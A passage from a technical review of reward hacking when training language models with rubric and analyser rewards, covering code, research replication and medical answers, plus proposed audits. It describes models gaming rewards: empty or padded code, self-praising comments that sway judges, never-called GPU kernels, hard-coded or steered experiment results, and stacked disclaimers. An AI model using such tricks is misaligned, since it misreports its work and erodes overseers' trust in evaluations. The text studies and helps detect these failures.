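The same problem affects a comparison between two kinds of quality reward. Yao, Wang and colleagues retrained the models with security unit tests in place of the detector. On a set of security tasks called SecCodePLT+, 31.7% of the retrained 7-billion-parameter model's programs worked and were clean, compared with 61.6% for the model trained with the detector. This measure favours the detector-trained model because the detector also decided which programs were clean. The ordinary pass rate is fairer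 because both models trained on the same functional tests. It was 63.4% with the security tests and 75.6% with the detector, so at least some of the advantage was real.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) systematically reviews 628 studies of ways to improve generated code, published between July 2021 and October 2026. Only 70 of them measured any aspect of quality beyond the one they were trying to improve. Where a technique did improve its target, correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower in about a quarter of cases and unreported in nearly three in ten. Kadam concludes that optimising a single automatic quality signal invites gaming, such as fixes that satisfy an analyser but not human reviewers, and policies that write trivial code.

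Kadam also reran ten techniques on four models and compared them with best-of-N selection, allowing each the same number of model calls. The scorer that picked the best sample gave considerable weight to an analyser. Two approaches used analysers more directly. One fed the findings back to the model for another attempt, and the other trained on them. They reliably beat selection only on the issue counts that their own analysers produced. A separate judge rated the code from the feedback loop lower on every model.

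A larger comparison tested 66 techniques on a single model, Gemma 4 31B. By point estimate, 51 of them improved on a single attempt, but compared with best-of-N selection, only one was clearly better on its main target and 22 were clearly worse. If all 66 were no better than selection, one or two would still be expected to appear clearly better by chance. Much of the improvement that studies report over a single attempt may therefore come from using more compute. The comparison may somewhat understate the value of training, which uses most of its compute once, while selection generates N samples for every task.

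When selection was used with either Gemma model in the main experiment, the chosen programs passed fewer hidden tests as the number of samples, N, increased. With more samples, a scorer that favours clean code has more chances to pick a program that is clean but wrong. This is a mild form of the drift towards empty code, and it occurs without any training.

The size of these losses is uncertain. The largest falls in correctness were on HumanEval+, a benchmark the models had probably seen in training, and they didn't appear on problems from programming contests held after the models' training data ended. Kadam, the review's only author, also used language models to screen studies and extract data, but reviewed every decision.

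#### Short code and long code

Length makes quality scores harder to interpret. A shorter program has fewer places for an analyser to flag problems, and Robeyns and Aitchison's formula does not divide the findings by the amount of code. They report that the model with the quality reward wrote shorter code on average than the control, and they count this as an advantage because shorter output costs less to generate. But part of the quality gain could come from brevity alone. The human comparison doesn't rule this out, because the raters also saw the difference in length.

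With a language model as the judge, the bias may instead be towards length. Kadam cites research showing that such judges and reward models favour longer answers, and that GRPO itself can lengthen responses, particularly incorrect ones. Neither the reward model bias nor the GRPO effect has been studied directly on code quality.

A fair test would compare programs of similar length that solve the same task. Dividing the number of findings by the number of lines would be simpler, but using that ratio as a reward would encourage padding the code.

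### Rubrics for each step of a solution

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards* used separate criteria for each problem in its trial on 12,000 coding problems, whereas analysers apply the same rules to every program. GPT-5 attempted each problem several times, and unit tests separated the correct attempts from the flawed ones. GPT-5 then wrote criteria that captured the differences. Some criteria reward an expected step, others penalise a known mistake, and a few reward an unusually good idea.

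Instead of giving the whole answer one rubric score, the step-wise method has the model write its solution in numbered steps, and works as follows:

1. A judge decides whether each criterion applies and which step it concerns.
2. The training program adds up the scores for each step and compares them with scores for the same step in other rollouts.
3. The result raises or lowers the probability of that step's text only.
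4. The test result produces a separate advantage, which applies to the whole answer.

A sound step in a failing program can still earn credit. The table shows the percentage of problems that versions of Qwen3-8B solved on four benchmarks.

| Training | LiveCodeBench v6 | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | TACO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.93 | 80.49 | 68.78 | 12.59 |
| Tests only | 40.07 | 87.80 | 77.25 | 30.69 |
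| One rubric score per answer | 40.93 | 87.80 | 75.13 | 29.52 |
| Step-wise rubric scores | 41.93 | 87.98 | 76.60 | 30.72 |

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards* suggests that the single rubric score did worse than tests alone on MBPP+ and TACO because summing a rubric into one score is fragile when unit tests already provide a dense signal. The step-wise version avoided most of that loss but wasn't consistently better than tests alone. It was 1.86 points ahead on LiveCodeBench, 0.65 behind on MBPP+, and nearly level on TACO and HumanEval+. Its 0.18-point lead on HumanEval+ is equivalent to less than a third of one problem out of 164.

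These figures are pass rates, so they can't show whether gaming fell. A model that learned shortcuts for its training tests may have no chance to use them on a benchmark's hidden tests. Measuring gaming would require examining the passing solutions. The paper did something similar in mathematics, where a judge checked individual steps in correct answers, but it reports only pass rates for code.

### Replicating a figure from a paper

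Research code has an even weaker metric. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, Faraday, to reproduce figures from published papers. An obvious metric would be how closely the new figure resembles the original. But an agent could score well by working out the numbers from the paper's text and plotting them, while an honest, smaller experiment could score badly even if it supported the same claim.

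The researchers built 310 tasks from 100 papers. They trained on the 242 tasks from machine learning papers and tested on the 68 from papers that apply AI to other sciences. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one figure removed, an hour to work, and a seventh of a high-end GPU. If the original experiment is too large, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version it can.

Faraday is a version of Qwen3.6-27B. It plans the research and leaves the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which ran on GPT-5.5 in the final evaluation.

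#### The rubric and its judge

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a five-dimension rubric for each task. A judge scores each dimension from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average score.

| Dimension | What the judge assesses | Shortcut it discourages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visual match | How closely the figure resembles the original | Submitting nothing |
| Scientific claim | How well the results support the paper's claim | A plausible figure with no finding |
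| Implementation | Whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes | Hard-coded results or a simpler method |
| Use of compute | Whether the agent made good use of its time and hardware | A token experiment |
| Integrity | Whether the agent followed its instructions and did not cheat | Invented data or a copied figure |

The five criteria in this single rubric protect each other from gaming, as tests and quality checks did in REAL, because only a real experiment can do well on all of them. An agent that does nothing and admits it could get full marks for integrity but would earn only about 0.2 overall. A figure drawn from invented data might get full marks for its appearance but should lose marks for implementation and integrity.

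However, averaging the scores penalises cheating only lightly. If the judge finds a breach of the rules that affects no other dimension, the agent loses at most a fifth of the reward. According to Faraday's instructions, fabricated results will score 0, but the reward defined in the paper has no rule that sets the total to 0 for fabrication.

Claude wrote the rubrics without seeing the original figures, so that the criteria would cover the paper's claims and not details such as axis ranges. Falck and colleagues also hid each rubric from Faraday during training, to encourage generally good replications instead of work aimed at particular criteria.

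Hiding the rubric stops an agent from reading the criteria and adjusting its report to match, but training can still reveal them indirectly. Training ran for 659 steps with 10 tasks each, and every task came up about 27 times, with eight attempts each time. Updates that favour the better-scoring attempts will gradually teach the model what the judge rewards. The main rules were also in Faraday's prompt, which prohibits hard-coding the plot and offers credit for honest work on a smaller scale.

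The judge is a coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5. It has ten minutes in the agent's workspace, with the code and its version history, the full rollout, the original figure and the same hardware. It can also rerun the code. In the work by Raghavendra and colleagues, the judges of repository patches saw only the patch. With the full rollout, a judge can check whether the data in a figure came from an experiment the agent ran. But ten minutes is too short to repeat an hour's work, and the judge is the same model that wrote most of the code, so it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

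Later in training, the reward was the average of three separate judgements. This average was about as stable as eight judgements from a simpler judge given the same general instructions for every task.

Stability is not the same as accuracy. The researchers took ten tasks on which the two judges disagreed and asked experts to rank six attempts at each. They measured agreement on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings):

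| Comparison | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Rubric judge with itself | 0.66 |
| Two experts | 0.30 |
| Rubric judge with experts | 0.19 |
| Simpler judge with experts | 0.15 |

When the two judges ranked a pair of attempts differently, the experts agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be chance (p = 0.109). They would presumably agree with it more often on less disputed tasks. But the rubric judge was far more consistent with itself than with people, which suggests that its rankings differ from experts' in systematic ways.

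#### Results and remaining gaming

Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks and 60% of the tasks from other sciences. The second figure matters more because Faraday had trained on the machine learning tasks. On the tasks from other sciences, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

These scores come from the rubric judge, so Faraday has the same advantage as a REAL model graded by its own detector. In a second human study, experts ranked all three agents' attempts in cases where the judge had put Faraday at least 0.2 ahead, and they placed Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings. This supports the judge's clearest verdicts but, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, can't show that experts would prefer Faraday on average.

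Faraday's lead over the other agents on the training tasks came from higher scores for visual match, support for the claim, and depth of experiment. It only matched Claude on implementation and integrity, the two dimensions that bear most directly on gaming. Training with the reward may have reduced Faraday's gaming, but this comparison gives no reason to think it games less than Claude.

Individual cases do show Faraday avoiding shortcuts that other agents took. The researchers looked at tasks where its lead was largest:

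- One figure tests whether an agent that learns skills in the game Minecraft can use them on new tasks. Faraday ran a phase in which the agent learned the skills. Claude's best attempt supplied a ready-made library that already included skills for the target tasks, so it did not test the learning at all.
- Another figure shows small neural networks that have learned to produce a regular rhythm. When training failed, Faraday's coding tool tried to set up the network by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. The GPT-5.5 baseline instead steered its network towards the answer with extra training signals, then picked a saved version that showed the desired result.

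In both cases, the shortcut resembles a lookup table because it gives the expected result without the process that should produce it. A criterion about implementation can catch shortcuts that a comparison of figures alone could miss. But these cases have the largest score gaps, so they don't show how often either agent takes shortcuts.

An experiment with prompts suggests which shortcuts persist. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the instructions for the GPT-5.5 baseline, using the judge's feedback on earlier attempts. The final version describes problems with integrity as "largely solved" and attributes most of the remaining losses to unfaithful experiments, misread constants and stopping early. It warns against giving a model the right answer in advance and against adjusting a simulation until it matches the paper. Both are subtler than inventing data, and an agent can disclose either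 one and still not have tested the claim. The new instructions hardly improved the baseline's score.

Falck and colleagues do not report how often Faraday still gamed its tasks after training. They suggest that judging a whole rollout afterwards may reduce the incentive to game, because the model then faces a moving target rather than a fixed test. This is doubtful if the judge has stable preferences, because a policy can learn to exploit them, as in the experiments by Wong and colleagues. Falck and colleagues leave open whether training on open-ended tasks can reduce reward hacking at scale.

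## When the model learns to satisfy the rubric

A rubric score can rise without the work improving. The judge may credit an answer for criteria it does not meet, or the answer may meet the criteria but get worse in ways they do not cover. For example, a false comment might convince the judge that the date parser checks every date against the calendar. Or the parser might include that check but add two hundred lines of unnecessary ones, because the rubric rewards checks and has no criterion about length. A better judge would catch the false comment but still give the longer parser full marks.

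Most studies of these failures come from medicine, science and writing, where the rubric is often the whole reward and there are no tests to check it against.

### Credit for criteria that the answer does not meet

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

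At checkpoints 25 training steps apart, they listed the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, meaning that it marked them as met at this checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these that the panel unanimously rejects:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

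If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
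| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Requiring a unanimous panel makes this a cautious measure, but the rise may not reflect new exploitation. A judge also changes some verdicts at random. When a model stops improving, genuine new credits become rare, so random ones make up more of the total and can push the rate up.

But random changes can't explain the rest of the evidence. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physicians' criteria, showed the same pattern. They rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 with GPT-4o-mini and then slipped to 0.277, whereas with GPT-OSS-120B they reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. The exploitation rate under GPT-4o-mini climbed by about the same 25 points in larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

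Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. The last column gives hypothetical examples for the date parser.

| Mistake | Share | What the judge does | Example in code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial credit | 36.0% | Passes a criterion with several requirements when the answer meets only some | Sees that the code accepts 29 February in leap years and doesn't check that it rejects it in others |
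| Filling in gaps | 34.6% | Infers something that the answer never states | Assumes that a tidy function raises the right error |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | Accepts a related idea or the right general topic | Takes a check that the month is at most 12 for a check against the calendar |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The judges already had instructions to fail a criterion if any part was missing, so repeating them is unlikely to help. Splitting each criterion into its parts would prevent some partial credit, but it can also reward useless answers, as the leap-year example showed. For code, testing both halves of that criterion on new dates avoids having to choose whether to split it.

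The panel is expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that needs no other judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sample answers, and compute how much less likely the model would be to write those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score gave no sign of this peak, since it was highest at or near the end of every run.

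### A higher score for a worse answer

This measure can't reveal that the rubric itself is incomplete. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the difference kept shrinking until the end of training. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but without a rubric it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Untrained | Trained |
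| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. A presence-based criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, while an absence-based criterion rewards it for avoiding something, such as a false statement. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include much more easily than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

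| Type of criterion | Share of rubric weight | Met before training | Met after training | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | +14.9 |
| Absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −2.0 |

The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Advice to see a doctor takes one sentence and fits almost any answer. The average answer also grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778 and contained more false claims. Shan and Shao describe this kind of exploitation as overfitting to a point estimate, where a single fixed rubric is the estimate of what makes a good answer.

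The size of the reversal depends partly on how the researchers prompted the judges. The rubric-free prompt had them rate conciseness and told them to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rubric-free rating fell by only 0.24, compared with 1.02 on the main set. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the weaker effects there to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but the trained model was the same and these judges saw no rubric, so the smaller fall in their ratings must be due to the HealthBench prompts themselves.

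The reversal is not universal either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained models on rubrics in four areas and asked two judges to compare the answers blind:

| Area | Untrained model preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained model preferred, GPT-5.6-luna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing, but they disagreed almost completely in science. A rubric-free judge is therefore not a neutral standard, and its preferences need checking too.

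### What makes a judge's bias easy to exploit

In ordinary training runs, a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows when the model begins to use them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time. (They are not the team behind Critic Rubrics.) Their environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

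reward = ordinary score + 0.5 · (1 if the answer has the planted feature, otherwise 0)

Each bonus rewarded one of four features: particular words, a fixed format, phrases that bless the reader, or praise of the answer itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two tasks, general instruction following and health questions. They counted hacking as starting once the bonus had clearly separated the two scores and the feature was common among high-scoring answers.

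Six of the eight runs ended in hacking. The table shows when the hacking began alongside an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means good answers had the feature more often than poor ones, and a ratio below 1 means the opposite.

| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
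| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, the model found a bias sooner when the feature tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that contain it. If the odds ratio were unrelated to timing, this order would still occur in both tasks about once in 36 times, so the evidence is suggestive but thin. A feature must also appear occasionally before the bonus can reinforce it. The two runs without hacking used blessings in instruction following and the fixed format in health answers, features that Wang and colleagues think were rare in those tasks.

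Once hacking had begun, how fast it spread depended on how hard the feature was to produce. Qwen3-4B, when told to, produced the particular words in every trial and self-praise in 95%, but the fixed format in only 66%. The format was the only feature that spread slowly. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made little difference to its speed, as the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers at both values.

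Self-praise was slow to appear but did the most damage. On an instruction-following benchmark, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, and 23.7 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Because a harmful bias can appear late, a short trial run could miss it.

A language model without access to the bonus compared rollouts from different stages of training and placed the start of hacking within 20 steps of the reference on average. Monitors that read each step separately missed it in three of the six runs.

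### Stronger judges and random criteria

A better judge can reduce this problem. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B reduced the loss in overall rubric-free quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The remaining loss is consistent with an incomplete rubric. Attacking a draft rubric before training, as *RubricArmor* does, may reveal some of the gaps.

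A better judge also costs more. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, Yang and colleagues paid 20 times as much per input token for their stronger judge as for the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and used the stronger one only for an evaluation every 20 steps. Their remedy needs no extra judging. At each training step, it removes a random share *f* of the criteria from the reward, keeping at least three, and scores every rollout in a group on the rest.

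This is the closest of these remedies to regularisation in the textbook sense. Ordinary dropout switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Rubric Dropout does the same to the reward. Let wₖ be the weight of criterion *k*, and let δₖ be the judge's verdict on one answer minus the group's average verdict. The answer's lead over its group is u = Σ wₖδₖ before GRPO divides by the spread. If each criterion drops out independently with probability *f*, then

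average lead = (1 − f) · u

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) · Σ (wₖδₖ)².

Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points. The first gets all 4 from a single heavy criterion, and the second gets 1 point from each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, both lead by 2 on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore gets a noisier signal in its favour. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition rather than as an established explanation of their results.

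The next table shows the share of rubric credit that the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave on separate benchmarks, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Model size and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
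| 4 billion, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

The science gains look real, because both dropout rates helped at every size. The medical gains are doubtful. Almost every figure comes from one training run. Yang and colleagues repeated only one medical setting, the 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout, and the second run scored 23.1%, which eliminates the whole gain.

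Dropout also slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peak without dropout was 67.5%, well above the late average with dropout. Stopping training near that peak would have preserved more of the score, if the developer had a reliable signal for when to stop.

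Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and each is dropped half the time, all three are absent on only one step in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, and report that this raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from one of two pairs of runs in the medical setting, and the other pair shows a loss of 1.1 points.

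For code, a developer should probably exempt vetoes from dropout. If the veto on fake kernels dropped out half the time, a fake would earn full reward on half the steps. Yang and colleagues mention exempting some criteria as a possible extension but did not test it.

### Grouping criteria so that they must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the scores on separate criteria. It reports training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measuring coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. One trained model's answer recommended calling the emergency services only after 2,165 characters of other material.

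The paper's remedy is the all-or-nothing grouping described earlier, with two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. Each group also has a failure clause naming something, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group whatever else the answer contains.

Suppose three criteria each carry a tenth of the rubric's weight. If they are scored separately and summed, meeting any one adds 0.1 to the reward. If they are grouped, the reward is 0.3 when all three are met and 0 otherwise. When the model meets each of the other two independently 20% of the time, meeting the third adds 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.012 on average. At 90%, it adds 0.243. Grouping therefore removes most of the reward for meeting one easy criterion when the model rarely meets the others.

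| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. In medicine, adding the failure clauses and rewriting the text recovered little more. In science, unchanged groups recovered at most 3.2 points, while rewritten groups recovered 7.5. Even the best version in the table left appropriateness well below the untrained model's, because the groups' scores are still added together and extra material can still earn points.

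The paper's appendix weakens its claim that aggregation is the main cause. Adding one heavily weighted criterion about directness, scope and fit to the user raised appropriateness to about 34 under the ordinary sum, almost as much as grouping did. Combined with the rewritten groups, it raised appropriateness to about 43. These results also support Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, since the original rubrics were missing something important. Some of the gain was to be expected, because the added criterion resembles the measure it improved.

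Two simpler remedies failed. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. The standard drift penalty restored appropriateness only at its highest setting (β = 0.04), where the model stopped learning and its coverage and length also stayed close to the untrained model's. All of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs included a smaller drift penalty of 0.01, which didn't prevent exploitation.

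### Which failures should carry over to code

None of these experiments trained a model to write code, so most of the case for code is inferred. It depends largely on whether tests would lower the reward for a given trick.

Self-praise should carry over to code generation as comments claiming that the code has a desired property. Tests ignore such comments, but they can sway language model judges. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that judges were typically more favourable to programs when these were given comments declaring the code correct, appeals to authority or longer variable names, none of which changed whether the code was correct. Attempts at mitigation did not remove the problem. The study tested judges on fixed programs, so it does not show that a policy would learn the trick. CHERRL's models did learn to praise themselves, though slowly, perhaps because praise was less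 common in good answers. A coding model would not face a comparable obstacle, because comments don't make a program less likely to pass its tests. Removing comments before the judge reads the code would be a simple defence, except for criteria about documentation.

Judges may also favour a style. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that judges systematically underestimated the correctness of human-written code and were positively biased towards code from language models. A policy could score higher from such a preference without adding any false comments.

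Models writing GPU kernels have already used unused code to meet a criterion. The criterion checked for the presence of the `@triton.jit` marker, and the models met it with kernels that they never called or whose output they ignored. Tests can't penalise code that has no effect. Deleting the suspect code and running the program again on new inputs would be a stricter check than recording which code runs. If every output stays the same, the code probably did nothing, although legitimate code for a rare case could also leave the outputs unchanged.

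Needless validation seems likely to carry over as well, and it is harder to catch. Like the medical disclaimers, it is easy to add and looks responsible. A parser might check three times that its input is a string and wrap every line in an error handler. Because the checks do run, neither a record of what ran nor a strict judge would find them missing. Tests fail only if a check rejects valid input or makes the program too slow. A criterion such as "raises `ValueError` for 30 February" is safer than "validates its input thoroughly", because a single check earns all the available credit. A limit on length may also help more in code than it did in medicine, where the main harm was a buried decision, because the excess itself is much of the harm in padded code.

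Analysers that count faults are absence-based, so they encourage shorter code rather than padding. Robeyns and Aitchison's models wrote shorter programs, and REAL's early models wrote empty ones. Tests are good at catching empty code but poor at catching padding, so a developer who adds them to a presence-based rubric has guarded against empty code, the less likely failure.

Some of the medical failures should be much less pronounced in code. A medical answer can make up for a missing referral with easy points elsewhere, but a program can't make up for failing a required test if it must pass to get any credit. Extra claims in a medical answer can be wrong without lowering the score, whereas an incorrect extra step in a program will often make a test fail. Partial credit and loose matching also matter less when running the program determines whether a criterion is met. These protections cover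 only behaviour that the tests exercise. If no test tries an injection attack and security is one item in a summed score, a program can still offset an injection vulnerability with points for tidy structure.

A developer can look for these incentives before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

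| Edit | Sum of criteria | Same criteria in groups | Rewritten groups with failure clauses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A harmless paraphrase changed each reward by about one point, so removing the key advice did not measurably lower the summed reward. For code, the equivalent edits would be adding a comment that praises the code, an unused function or a redundant check to a genuine solution, or deleting a step that the tests don't cover. If the reward rises after any of the additions, or barely falls after the deletion, training will probably push the model towards writing code with that change.

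## Testing for gaming that the rubric missed

When a rubric flags fewer solutions late in training, the model may be gaming less, or it may have learned to game in ways the rubric doesn't flag. The flagged share alone can't separate the two, because (leaving false alarms aside) it is a product:

share flagged = share gamed × share of gamed solutions that the rubric catches.

Suppose the share of solutions that the rubric flags as gamed falls from 18% to 2%. If the rubric still catches 90% of gamed solutions, gaming has fallen from 20% to about 2%. If it now catches only 10%, gaming is still at 20%. To find out which happened, a developer needs an audit that measures gaming using evidence the reward never used.

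### Evidence that took no part in training

| Evidence | What it can expose | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out tests | Stored answers; shortcuts that fit only the visible tests | Copied fixes; shortcuts that also work on the held-out inputs |
| Metric recomputed with untouched code | Edited tests, graders and tools | Anything the original grader would have rewarded anyway |
| Judge from another model family, with different criteria | Shortcuts visible in the code or rollout | Weaknesses it shares with the training judge |
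| People reading a random sample | Kinds of gaming that nobody thought to check for | Rare gaming; subtle gaming in long code |

The new judge needs its own criteria because a judge that applies the old rubric misses whatever the rubric missed. Mahmoud and colleagues' cross-family panel preferred the trained model's medical answers when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

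An audit could go as follows:

1. Before training, set aside tests, whole tasks and a judge that the reward will not use, and store them where the agent cannot reach them.
2. At several checkpoints, including one before training, apply every check to the same solutions.
3. Have people read solutions on which the checks disagree, plus a random sample of those that every check passes, without knowing which model wrote them.
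4. If a finding leads to a new criterion, replace the evidence behind it before the next audit, since it has now influenced the reward.

The whole tasks in the first step matter because a fall in gaming on unfamiliar tasks is harder to explain as the model learning to evade one judge. In the training environment of *Countdown-Code* (2026), a wrong solution can get full marks only if the model edits a file, so a file comparison catches every case. Heavier penalties there also reduced gaming on two sets of programming problems outside training, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset. The model had no way to fool the detector during training, so there is less reason to expect the same result with a fallible judge.

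### A four-way comparison

Even a real fall in gaming may have another cause than the rubric's criteria. Four versions of the same training run can separate the possibilities:

| Training | What it contributes |
| --- | --- |
| Metric only | The amount of gaming without a rubric |
| Metric plus rubric | The result to explain |
| Metric plus shuffled rubric | The effect of adding any second score |
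| Metric only, in a gaming-proof environment | What the model can achieve honestly |

Wong and colleagues, like *Steering RL Training*, used the first and last of these as reference points, along with the model before training. Their coding environment could give correct and gamed solutions the same test reward, and it had no length penalty or other incentive that would favour gaming. The difference between the two trained reference models therefore comes from the loophole.

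The shuffled rubric is needed because any second score changes training. It breaks ties between rollouts that GRPO would otherwise ignore, and it adds noise that can slow learning. A model that learns more slowly may also find the loophole later, so a short experiment could end before the gaming appears and make it look as if the rubric had prevented it.

A simple way to shuffle is to give each rollout the rubric score of another rollout in its group. This preserves the group's set of scores but breaks their link with gaming. Using a rubric from a different task would work less well, because most programs would fail all its criteria and GRPO cancels identical scores.

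*Using Experience Twice* (2026) includes a related control in a simulated shopping task. Its method generates several candidate rubrics and keeps those that agree best with the outcome rewards. Choosing among the candidates at random lowered the success rate by 3.40 and 7.15 percentage points for two model sizes. But the randomly chosen rubrics were still relevant to the task, so this control tests the selection step, not whether an irrelevant score would have helped as much.

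Here is how a developer might read a set of invented results:

| Training | Held-out tests passed | Gamed, according to the audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metric only | 40% | 50% |
| Metric plus shuffled rubric | 42% | 45% |
| Metric plus rubric | 55% | 10% |
| Gaming-proof environment | 60% | 2% |

The loophole lowered the model's score on held-out tests by 20 points. The rubric recovered 15 of them and the shuffled version recovered 2, so the criteria themselves account for about 13. The 2% in the last row estimates the audit's false-alarm rate, provided the environment really is gaming-proof. If the rubric-trained model had passed only 41% of the held-out tests, an audited gaming rate of 10% would be suspicious. Either the model was gaming in ways the audit also missed, or the rubric had stopped it from learning. In *Steering RL Training*, the models penalised by a perfect monitor did slightly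 better than the one trained without a loophole, so the gaming-proof result is a reference point more than a strict ceiling.

Each version needs several runs. If three of six runs end in gaming, chance alone would put all three in the same arm one time in ten. With four of eight, the figure is about one in 35. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured how unreliable small comparisons are by running combinations of coding agent and language model 52 times each on one task. When they compared two agents on the same model by the average of three runs, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate the number of runs per arm needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as

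16 × (standard deviation between runs)² / (difference)².

If the gaming rate varies by 15 points between training runs, detecting a 20-point difference takes 9 runs per arm, and detecting a 10-point difference takes 36. Few developers can afford that many runs of a large model, so comparisons like this will usually detect only large effects unless they use a small model.

### How many solutions to read

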